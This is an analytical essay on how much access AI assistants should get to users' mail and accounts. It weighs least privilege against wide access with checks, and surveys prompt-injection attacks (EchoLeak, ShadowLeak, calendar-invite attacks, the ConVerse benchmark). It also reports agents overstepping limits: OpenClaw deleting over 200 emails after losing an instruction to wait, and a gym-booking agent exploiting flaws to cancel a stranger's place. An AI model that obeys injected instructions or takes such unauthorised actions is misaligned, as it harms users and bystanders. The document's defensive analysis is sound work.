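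Companies treat consumers' data differently from business customers' data. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, written when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent in 2025, pointed out that a training setting called "Improve the model for everyone" was on by default for consumers. OpenAI did not train on data from its enterprise, team and student customers. The campaign group argued that companies should get everyone's agreement before training on their data, and warned that companies would be tempted to make data controls easier to bypass.

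Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 to ask users whether it could train on their chats. If a user agrees, it keeps their chats for up to five years; otherwise, it normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on European adults' public posts and their questions to its AI, and offered a form to object. According to Woodward, Google trains on prompts and responses but not directly on inboxes or photo libraries.

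Training is a weaker reason for broad access than advertising or memory. A company needs data about a particular user to personalise that user's ads or answers, but improving a model requires varied examples, and one more mailbox adds very little to millions of conversations. The company could train only on data from volunteers, although they might use their assistants differently from other people.

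### Companies that already hold the data

OpenAI has to ask a Gmail user for permission to read the mailbox, and Google decides which permissions exist. Gemini needs only the user's agreement to link services that Google already runs. New America reports that companies have begun to restrict the APIs that outsiders use to reach their services and give their own agents privileged connections. It argues that a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol could make switching easier, but only if the services behind it stay open.

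Restrictions on what outside apps can read are hard to judge because they are also good security. If Google let rivals search for one message but not read the whole mailbox, it would be following least privilege and weakening a competitor at the same time. A reasonable test is whether Google held Gemini to the same limit.

A company that holds personal data can also use it to favour itself. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes this as a problem of divided loyalties. Its main example is Amazon, which in April 2025 introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made this part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend purchases.

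The shopper gets more choice and less typing. Amazon keeps the shopper in its app and can collect data on purchases from its competitors. It could also steer recommendations towards companies that advertise with it. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. The brief shows that Amazon has a motive and an opportunity to steer people, but presents no evidence that it does. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence, because shoppers never see the options that the agent passed over.

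For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough. They want legislators to impose a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, on companies that build or run agents, starting with fields such as finance and health care. A company would have to reveal commercial relationships that might influence its agent, and could not steer users towards its own products in ways that materially harm their interests. It would also need users' consent before certain high-stakes actions.

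Another part of the proposal would cut off several of the sources of revenue described above. A company could use the data its agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to advertising, training or another commercial use. The brief compares using the data without consent to a lawyer trading shares on a client's confidential information, which breaches the lawyer's duty even if the client loses nothing. This rule would not by itself limit how much an agent reads. Genasci Smith and colleagues address that separately. They observe that people routinely give agents far more access than any single task requires, and they recommend a law limiting access to what the agent needs to carry out the user's instruction.

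### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows why a company might choose more access than is good for everyone affected. It is an illustration, and the numbers are arbitrary. Let b be the breadth of an assistant's access. The company earns 12b from it and spends b² on providing it. Users and bystanders suffer harm worth b², and the company bears a share λ of that harm, for example through fines or compensation. It chooses b to maximise its profit:

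12b − b² − λb²

One more unit of breadth brings in 12 and costs the company about 2b + 2λb. Profit is highest where these are equal, which gives

b = 6/(1 + λ)

| Share of harm the company bears (λ) | Breadth it chooses (b) | Total harm | Company's profit | Profit minus the harm left to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1) | 3 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Half (0.5) | 4 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| A fifth (0.2) | 5 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
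| None (0) | 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

A company that bears a fifth of the harm chooses a breadth of 5, while one that bore all of it would choose 3. Total harm is 25 at a breadth of 5, compared with 9 at a breadth of 3, and the company bears 5 of the 25. If the company had good intentions and chose 3 anyway, its profit would fall by 16 per cent, from 30 to 25.2, a loss that a less careful rival might not accept.

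In the model, harm grows faster than the breadth of access. This is plausible because combining sources can reveal things that no single source does. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent could infer financial distress or cognitive decline from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. But nobody has measured how harm grows with breadth, and a different relationship would change the model's results.

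The model also leaves out what users know. If users knew the exact risk, they would pay less for an assistant with broad access, and the company would bear their share of the harm through the lower price, even without fines. But few people can estimate the chance that a malicious email will cause an assistant to act against them. Bystanders, such as a friend whose messages are in the user's mailbox, cannot influence the price even if they understand the risk perfectly, because they are not customers.

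The model also leaves out reputation. A company that expects a scandal to drive users away has a reason to limit access before any court gets involved, though lock-in weakens this pressure by making it harder for users to leave. The model doesn't count the benefits users get beyond what they pay, either. If those are large, the breadth that is best for everyone could be above 3. Finally, b combines reading, keeping and acting into one number, although a company can set each separately.

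### When trust earns money

Companies often reply that they have good reason to be careful, because people won't connect a mailbox to an assistant they distrust. OpenAI calls protecting trust its "North Star" in advertising and says it puts trust ahead of revenue. Some of its rules, such as keeping ads away from conversations about health, do appear to cost it money. It also reports that its measures of trust have stayed strong as ads have spread, but gives no figures.

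Anthropic is better evidence that a company can prosper without selling ads. According to Rijo, its revenue, all from subscriptions and metered use, rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the only profitable quarter among those it disclosed.

Anthropic is strongest, however, among business customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quoted Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott, who thought Claude had a solid base of business users but was uncompetitive as a consumer product. Businesses can employ people to read contracts and negotiate over data, which most individuals cannot do. Anthropic's success is therefore weak evidence of whether consumers would reward a company for restraint. Forlini (2026) suggested in Fortune's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could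 have the upper hand* that OpenAI's consumer business might even give it the better financial story.

Trust also takes time to produce revenue, and companies preparing to sell shares may want revenue sooner. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) described a report that OpenAI wanted its employees to concentrate on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users. OpenAI could do this without weakening privacy, for example by selling more subscriptions. But the focus on short-term revenue makes features that bring in money this quarter more attractive than restrictions that prevent a future scandal.

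Customers can reward a company for restraint only if they can observe it. They notice ads and requests for permission to send an email, but they can't easily tell whether an assistant read five messages or five thousand to find the one from their dentist. A company that built the narrower search would therefore have trouble charging more for it unless an independent party could confirm the difference.

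## The case for least privilege: limit what a deceived or mistaken assistant can do

A narrow assistant may be hard to sell, but security engineers' argument for it doesn't depend on what customers notice. Language models still sometimes obey instructions hidden in what they read, and anyone who has a user's email address can send them text. An assistant that reads mail will therefore sooner or later read an instruction from a stranger, and it may follow it. The harm depends on what the assistant can reach and do. Supporters of least privilege conclude that safety has to come from limits on access, which a deceived model can't lift, rather than from the model's judgment.

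The argument has a gap, because a model that fails rarely enough might be safe without any limits. A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement:

expected loss = n × p × L

Here n is the number of malicious messages an assistant reads, p is the chance that the model obeys one, and L is the average loss when it does. Spam filters reduce n, better training reduces p, and narrower access reduces L. Halving p reduces the expected loss as much as halving L. Supporters of least privilege prefer to reduce L because a designer can know its upper limit in advance. If an assistant has permission to write only to the dental clinic, no message can make it write to anyone else. By contrast, p depends on messages that attackers haven't written yet, and they can keep trying until one works.

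Narrow access also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes, which need no attacker at all.

### How often models give way

Published figures for p range from about 1 per cent to almost 90 per cent, depending on the model and the test. At the low end, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that about 1 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 when it used a web browser with the company's new safeguards. Anthropic still called that a meaningful risk.

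The high figures come from *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026), a benchmark for a situation that will become common if assistants take over people's errands. The user's assistant negotiates with a dishonest agent that represents another company. The benchmark has twelve fictional users who want to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance. Each has emails, a calendar and records of matters such as health and money, and the assistant has tools for tasks such as sending email or cancelling a policy. The outside agent has a catalogue of 158 to 184 options in each of the three fields, so it can do real business while it pursues one of 864 attacks.

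Of those attacks, 611 sought private information. The other 253 tried to make the assistant do something the user didn't want, such as cancel a medical appointment or pay for an unnecessary extra. The outside agent rarely needed crude commands, because it could offer plausible reasons over several turns. It might say that knowing how often relatives visit would help it find the right guest room. GPT-5 judged each attack by comparing the conversation transcript with a list of private details or forbidden actions that the researchers had prepared. One of the researchers checked 120 of these verdicts by hand and found two errors.

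The results for travel planning were as follows.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the trip planned (privacy tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

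Claude Sonnet 4 gave away private details in more than half of the privacy attacks but did what the attacker wanted in only 4 per cent of the security attacks. The low security figure is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on a model's judgment before it acts. But GPT-5, which planned about as much of the trip, fell for most attacks of both kinds, so general ability did not ensure caution. The models that planned the most of the trip also tended to leak more, perhaps partly because a model that leaves a third of the plan unfinished has fewer chances to reveal anything.

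Gomaa and colleagues also told two models to first consider whether each disclosure or action was necessary. The success rate of privacy attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67 to 44 per cent, a real improvement but still a very high rate.

These numbers are not the failure rate of an assistant on sale today, because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the users and their data are fictional, and nobody approves actions in advance. Every outside agent in the test is also an attacker, but most real hotels and insurers are not. The test is most useful as evidence that a polite, relevant request can succeed where an obvious trick would fail.

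A low rate is less comforting than it looks, because attackers can repeat themselves. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of attacks succeed, someone whose assistant reads 50 malicious emails has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one successful attack. If a tenth of a per cent succeed, the chance is about 5 per cent. An attacker who sends one email to each of a million such assistants would still succeed with about a thousand of them. Real attempts aren't independent, since a wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Many users could therefore be safe for months and then become vulnerable on the same day.

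Attackers also adapt. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers got past all twelve defences examined. The first premise therefore holds in its modest form, that models sometimes obey malicious instructions. If a future model obeyed only one malicious email in a billion, even under determined attack, the case for narrow access would have to rest on ordinary mistakes and on privacy.

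### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Users can check for this combination themselves. An assistant with any two of these features is fairly safe from data theft, but if it has all three, an attacker could plant an instruction in the content that gets the assistant to collect private data and send it to the attacker.

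A mailbox has the first two features because it holds private messages and receives messages from strangers. Permission to send email adds the third. Removing that permission may not be enough, because loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link can also carry data out. Many services reset passwords by email, so, as Fowler points out, an attacker who controls an assistant with access to the mailbox might take over the owner's other accounts.

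Willison is especially worried about people who connect tools from several makers. One tool may read private files, another may fetch web pages, and a third may send messages. Each may be reasonable by itself, but a user who installs all three creates the dangerous combination, and none of the makers can prevent it.

Meta adapted this test for developers in its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which lists three things an agent might be able to do: process untrustworthy inputs, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of them in a session, meaning a stretch of work that shares one context window. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, with a person or some other reliable check approving what it does.

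The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. In the dental example, the stranger might tell the assistant to delete the clinic's message instead of sending bank statements. Meta's rule covers this, but the trifecta doesn't, because no data leaves the mailbox.

The usual dental assistant has all three properties because it reads strangers' mail, can search the whole mailbox, and can write to anyone. A designer could make it comply with the rule in several ways.

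| Change to the assistant | What the stranger's email could still achieve | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It reads mail only from the clinic's address | Nothing, unless the stranger can forge that address | Messages that the clinic sends through another service |
| It reads no mail, and the user pastes in the clinic's message | Nothing, because the email never reaches the model | The search, which was much of the work |
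| It writes only to the clinic | A false reply that cancels or moves the appointment | Messages to anyone else, such as a partner who needs the car |
| The user approves every message and change | Whatever the user approves without reading closely | Work done while the user is asleep |

Letting the assistant write only to the clinic looks like the best trade-off. The stranger can no longer steal anything, and the user loses very little on this errand. But the stranger could still cause a missed appointment. To prevent that, the designer would also have to restrict the reply's content, for example to confirming the date the clinic proposed.

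Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. This approach fits the dental errand poorly, because the assistant reads the untrusted mail first and has to send its reply last.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting on Hacker News as simonw, 2025) fairly objected that Meta's diagram of the rule marked untrusted input combined with the power to change things as "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if it follows instructions on a web page. Meta accepted this and revised the diagram.

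Counting properties is also cruder than least privilege. The rule makes no distinction between an assistant that can read one private email and one that can read 60,000, although a successful attack on the second would usually be far worse. Meta recognises that its rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive. OpenAI's dots do a lot of this kind of work.

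Six government security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain gave stricter advice in May 2026, in joint guidance for organisations that build or use AI agents. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises "never granting" agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data. CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency and one of the co-authors, repeated that advice in its announcement. The guidance's examples of excessive permission include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

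In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. This resembles the mailbox permission that a user grants in March and an assistant relies on in September. An attacker later gets into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. The scenario is hypothetical, so it explains a risk but does not show how common that risk is.

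The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most mailbox assistants, even one that could read only a single message from a dentist, since medical appointments are sensitive. Least privilege is more permissive because it allows sensitive tasks as long as the assistant has only the access each task needs.

### What has gone wrong so far

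Attacks on real products show more clearly which limits would have mattered. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an attacker could exploit Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook, by sending its user a single email. The user didn't have to click on anything, because Copilot read incoming mail in the background. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an attacker could have reached internal emails, spreadsheets and chats. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw, named EchoLeak by Aim, in April, found further problems in May and finished the fix about five months after Aim's discovery. It said that no customers were affected.

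Copilot's protections for keeping each user's files private from other people didn't stop the attack, because Copilot was using its own user's access. It was a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file. Limiting its access to the task would have helped much more, since an assistant doesn't need to open spreadsheets to scan new mail. Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, proposed a more fundamental fix, redesigning agents so that they no longer mix trusted instructions with untrusted data.

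ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web or a user's own accounts and writes a report. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* explains that the security company Radware could trigger the attack just by sending an email. Radware demonstrated it on Gmail, and SecurityWeek listed other services that Deep Research could reach, including Google Drive, Dropbox, Outlook and Microsoft Teams. Radware found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw and confirmed that the attack no longer works. SecurityWeek dates the repair to early August 2025, while Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI gave Radware the date of 3 September.

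Letting Deep Research read less mail would have reduced the possible loss from ShadowLeak but not eliminated it, because a user who asks for a report on a year of correspondence wants the tool to read all of it. Limiting what the tool can send out is more useful. Deep Research could have studied the mailbox in one session and the open web in another, with no private mail in the session that contacted outside websites. A user who wanted both in one report would have had to combine the results or approve what passed between the sessions.

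In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated fourteen attacks on Google's Gemini using malicious text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Some went beyond stealing data. Because Gemini could control devices in the home and open other apps on the user's phone, an attack could make it operate a boiler or start a video call. The researchers rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical, then lowered their ratings to between very low and medium after Google added defences. Google said that criminals had not used the attacks.

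Narrower access would have helped most in this case. Summarising the week's appointments doesn't require control of the heating, so access limited to that task would have excluded the boiler. But Google's defences also greatly reduced the risk, so the study gives some support to keeping broad access and improving the checks.

The best-known mistake, which involved no attacker, happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. OpenClaw had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. AI Incident Database's *Incident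 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the probable cause. The larger inbox filled the model's context window, so the software compressed the earlier text, a step called compaction. According to Yue, compaction removed the instruction to wait.

Least privilege would have prevented the deletions, which Yue's expertise and weeks of testing did not. She had asked OpenClaw only for suggestions, which it could have made with read-only access. With that limit, it could not have deleted anything even after losing her instruction. The instruction was text in the context window, where the software could drop it, while a permission setting would have stayed in force outside the model.

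A case from August 2026 shows that limits on the user's side cannot prevent every harm. An Australian man asked his assistant to get him into gym classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that any customer could cancel another's place, and it cancelled a stranger's. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant could not reverse the cancellation.

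The assistant needed access to the gym's booking system to do this errand at all, and giving it less access to the man's email would have made no difference. The gym's software did not check whether the customer making each change was allowed to make it, a check that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. A connection that offered only "book a class" and "join a waiting list" might have stopped the assistant, but an assistant with a browser can try anything the website accepts. The directorate used the case to extend its advice to individuals. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it told them to avoid giving agents broad access and to have a person review what agents do, particularly where other users may be involved.

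### What an assistant keeps, and about whom

Privacy campaigners object to broad access even when nobody attacks the assistant and it makes no mistakes. Privacy International warns that assistants will create new data about people and store it in the cloud, out of the user's reach. It expects governments to seek access to this data. It also asks what happens to the data of the user's family and employer.

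Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, made a related argument at the SXSW conference in March 2025. She described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and messages the user's friends about it. It would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages, and would probably have to send some of that data to a server for processing. Encryption that protects a message between two phones can't stop an assistant from reading it after it arrives, and the friend who wrote it hasn't agreed to any of this.

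A user can consent to an assistant remembering things about them, but it's much less clear that this consent covers the people who write to them. If an assistant turns a sister's email about her illness into a lasting note, she can't see or correct the note and may not know it exists. The usual defense of this access is that recipients have always been free to show a letter to someone else. A human secretary may read the boss's mail, and Gmail already stores both sides of a conversation. This defense works reasonably well for an assistant that reads a message, replies and keeps nothing, but it is weaker for one that keeps lasting notes.

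Information stored in an assistant's memory also spreads. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, describe a scheduling assistant that remembers a medical restriction and uses it to propose an appointment. The company that hosts the assistant may observe it consulting the memory, the booking service sees which time it chose, and a later session may recover the restriction from a summary. Lin and colleagues warn that deleting a record does not by itself remove what the software has derived from it. Suppose the dental patient can attend only after four because of regular hospital treatment. If the patient deletes the original note, a summary that says "has treatment most afternoons" may remain.

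Task-scoped access doesn't solve this problem unless it also covers storage. An assistant could lose access to the mailbox as soon as the clinic has its reply and still keep the patient's medical history for years. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, note that data an agent writes to memory in one session can surface in another and, in some systems, reach a different user.

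Memory is a security risk as well. A malicious email normally affects only the session in which the assistant reads it. But McKerchar points out that if the email causes the assistant to save a false memory, such as a new address for sending invoices, that memory can load in every later session. The user may have deleted the email long before the assistant acts on the false memory. An essay that Willison (2025) quotes says that users must either clear the memory and lose all the context or keep the contamination. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant saves anything would help, although few people would want to check every note.

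ConVerse gives some idea of how far limiting what an assistant reads could protect private facts. Gomaa and colleagues divided each user's information into three groups: facts unrelated to the task, facts on the same subject that the user had no need to share, and facts that the outside company needed in a general form. In one test, a woman's email to her partner about the home they want to buy mentions that they need two or three bedrooms, that they have a fertility appointment in December, and that her father has a new job at a named company. The estate agent needs to know only about the bedrooms.

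Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the unrelated kind of fact in 58 per cent of the attacks in the insurance tests and 72 per cent in the home-buying tests. An assistant can't reveal what it has never read, so limiting its access to relevant documents should prevent many of these leaks. But the rates were highest, at 94 and 91 per cent, for facts that the company needed only in a general form, where the assistant gave exact details. Narrower access to documents would prevent few of those leaks, because the number of bedrooms and the fertility appointment are in the same email, and something would have to extract the first and leave out the second. Gomaa and colleagues did not test assistants with narrower access, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

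### Many flaws, few known victims

Supporters of broad access can point out that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. Neither EchoLeak nor ShadowLeak has a known victim. The calendar attacks were a demonstration, and one person lost some emails to OpenClaw. Fowler, who finds the idea of an agent in the mailbox frightening, had heard of no major breach by February 2026. McKerchar, whose employer sells security products, still describes the threat as "mostly theory". If attacks succeeded as often as they do in ConVerse, and criminals were making a serious effort, there ought to be many victims by now.

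Some victims may not know what happened. In EchoLeak, Copilot could hide where its instructions had come from, so a user would have had nothing to trace. But a very large wave of thefts would probably still have come to light, because criminals steal data to use it, and people notice when money leaves their accounts.

A more likely explanation is that criminals have had little reason to attack assistants. Until recently, few people had one that could both read their mail and act without asking, and deceiving people directly still works well. That may be changing. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32 per cent more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The study counted attempts rather than successes, and it did not cover mailboxes. But at least one attacker has succeeded. Willison reports that the developers of Cline, a coding tool,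 were slow to deal with a warning about a prompt-injection weakness, and that someone exploited the weakness to publish an unauthorised version of the program. That version installed OpenClaw on users' machines and apparently did little else.

Least privilege also partly explains the lack of victims. By June 2025 Willison had counted data-stealing flaws of this type in more than a dozen products, and the makers had fixed almost all of them promptly. They usually closed the route through which data could leave, which reduced L in the formula, but left the model as easy to deceive as before, so p did not change. When supporters of broad access cite the good record, they are therefore partly citing the results of limiting access.

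But those repairs did not require the companies to stop their assistants from reading widely. The security record so far strongly supports limits on sending, deleting and controlling devices, and supports limits on reading less strongly. The best arguments for limiting reading are about privacy and about how much data an attacker could take if another way to extract it appeared.

A good safety record may also make companies overconfident. Willison compares companies' growing habit of trusting their models to the organisational failures behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where a risk that had done no harm for years came to seem normal. The comparison suggests caution about repairing assistants one flaw at a time, though it doesn't prove that a disaster is coming. Microsoft's first attempt to fix EchoLeak failed, and Willison considers the possible routes out of an assistant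 almost limitless. A company that closes each route only after someone reports it depends on honest researchers finding the next one before attackers do. If the dental assistant can write only to the clinic and has no other way to send data, the company has far fewer routes to find.

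## The case for wide access with checks before actions

An assistant that can write only to the dental clinic is hard to turn against its user, but the largest companies mostly sell assistants that people can connect to whatever they like, and then check what the assistant is about to do.

This compromise treats reading data differently from acting on it. Most of the harm in the attacks and accidents described so far came from actions, and a check before each action doesn't restrict useful reading.

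Supporters can also argue that tight limits backfire, because people who find them annoying remove them and lose the protection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe this with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. Some users got tired of the requests and switched to Full Access, which removes the sandbox. A sizeable minority inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost any program Codex might write. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same worry in 1975 when they called for protection that people would find easy to use.

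OpenAI also defends the compromise in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), which accepts that the industry has not fully solved some of the risks of connecting an assistant to the web, but argues that users should decide whether to take them. This is a fair argument about risks to the user's own email, but it is weaker for a friend whose messages are in the mailbox, because the friend gets no say.

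Finally, checks that use a model should improve as models do. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risky actions and at working out what the user wanted. If that continues, users could get more protection each year without giving up any access.

### What a dot may do alone

OpenAI's dots combine several of these controls. The user chooses which apps to connect and can set preferences in Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. *Use Grok Bot* describes a similar arrangement for xAI's rival agent. A feature called Auto Review examines each action, such as running a command or using a connected app, and lets most of them go ahead. If an action matches one of the user's "Ask first" rules, the bot always shows the proposed action and waits for an answer. Auto Review counts only the user's own messages as requests, so it should not treat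 a line in a stranger's email about forwarding bank statements as one.

A rule such as "ask before writing to anyone new" would catch that email, but the user has to think of it beforehand. The software also has to store the rule outside the model's context window, unlike the instruction that OpenClaw lost.

Approval requirements for connected apps can loosen over time. When ChatGPT asks to send a message, the user may be able to approve just that action or also approve all later low-risk actions through the same account. For some personal accounts, choosing "Always allow" stops the repeated requests for supported actions. However, a saved approval does not override OpenAI's other safety protections.

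ChatGPT's access to websites has grown quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI still told users that ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. By August the browser could keep a signed-in session, and since 2 December dots have been able to use saved logins. By default, ChatGPT asks before opening a new site in the browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can instead let ChatGPT judge each address, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

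Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article from a security news site, describes the sign-in process. The dot asks to sign in, the user checks the address and approves a saved login, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model doesn't see the password. Users can also type a password into a secure form. Before that form appears, a separate model checks for signs that the request is a trick.

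Hiding the password prevents the model from leaking it, but a deceived dot doesn't need the password once it is inside the account. Suppose a user approves a login to an electricity company so a dot can check one bill. While the session lasts, the dot can return for a different purpose without a new login approval. OpenAI relies on further checks inside the account. Dots should ask before making a payment or a booking, and the user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. These rules don't require the dot to ask before reading another page of the account.

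Users have less control over what a dot keeps. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI's warning that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". If a user turns off ChatGPT's memory, ChatGPT stops sharing memories with the dot, but the dot keeps what it already has. A separate Activity view lists what a dot has done, which should help users trace mistakes.

### Lockdown Mode

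Most of these controls depend on a model or a person making a good decision each time. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes many of those decisions. OpenAI introduced it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. It is deterministic, meaning fixed rules determine which features are available whatever the model produces, so a cleverly worded email can't turn a disabled feature back on.

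On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode limits or disables live web access, images in replies, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads. It also restricts network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only copies that OpenAI has stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Several of these features, including images and Deep Research, are known ways for data to leak.

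Lockdown Mode makes it much harder for an attacker to receive any data, but it does not make the model harder to deceive. A malicious instruction in a stored web page could still lead the model to give the user a false answer.

It also removes most of what makes a personal assistant useful. Without a live connection to the mailbox, ChatGPT can't search for the clinic's latest message or reply to it, so the user has to paste in the message and send the answer. Organisations have more flexibility, because administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. An administrator could allow staff to search their mail through ChatGPT but not to send any. That is much closer to least privilege, although the limits apply to a person's role and do not change with each task.

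OpenAI's February announcement described Lockdown Mode as "not necessary for most users" and aimed it at people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Attackers have more reason to target such people, and the lack of known victims among ordinary users supports OpenAI's view. But in June OpenAI recommended the setting more broadly, to people who want a more conservative ChatGPT when working with sensitive information or connected features, which describes almost anyone who has connected a mailbox. OpenAI still offers strict limits as an exception, which shows that it expects most customers to prefer the product with wider access.

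For everyone else, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features. It announced the labels for ChatGPT, Codex and its browser Atlas, which it has since retired. In Codex, the label appears beside the setting for internet access and explains the risks and when such access is appropriate. Developers can act on the warning on the same screen by restricting Codex to a list of approved websites. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

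According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers labelled features as optional, early-access products, outside the standard warranties for its other services. This fits the argument from choice, since people who knowingly accept a risk have less reason to complain. But excluding these features from the warranties may also shift some of the harm from the company to users when something goes wrong. In the simple model given earlier, a company that bears less of the harm chooses broader access.

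### How Chrome confines its agent

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes a design that includes checks on the agent's actions but also limits which sites it can use for a given task.

Suppose the user asks Chrome to find the dental appointment in a webmail account and confirm it on the clinic's booking site. A Gemini model, the planner, reads the pages and proposes each step. Google has trained it on known attacks and steers it towards the user's instructions rather than those on the page. Parker still calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted text.

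Before the planner can use a site, a separate gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the task. Chrome identifies sites by origin, which is roughly the first part of a web address and is shared by, for example, all pages of one webmail service. The design sorts relevant origins into two Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. For the dental errand, the webmail service and the booking site would probably both need to be read-writable, while a map showing the clinic's location could be read-only. If an advertisement embedded in the booking page comes from an unrelated origin, Chrome doesn't pass it to the model.

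The planner can request a new origin but can't approve it. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also limits model-generated URLs to known public ones, because an attacker could otherwise get the agent to put private data into a URL and visit it.

Once the planner has chosen an action, a second Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic reviews it. Parker says that the research system CaMeL partly inspired this design. The critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the web page that led to it. It checks whether the action serves the user's goal, then approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. If it fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user.

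Some steps also need the user's confirmation. Chrome asks before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking or medical sites. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model can't see. The agent should also pause before making a purchase or payment or sending a message. Another classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, scans every page for prompt injection and can stop actions that result from it.

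Origin Sets are a form of task-scoped access, because a site relevant to the dental errand may be blocked during the next task. They show that a company can combine wide access with a degree of least privilege. A person may be signed in to fifty sites in Chrome, but an agent working on the dental errand should be able to use only a few of them.

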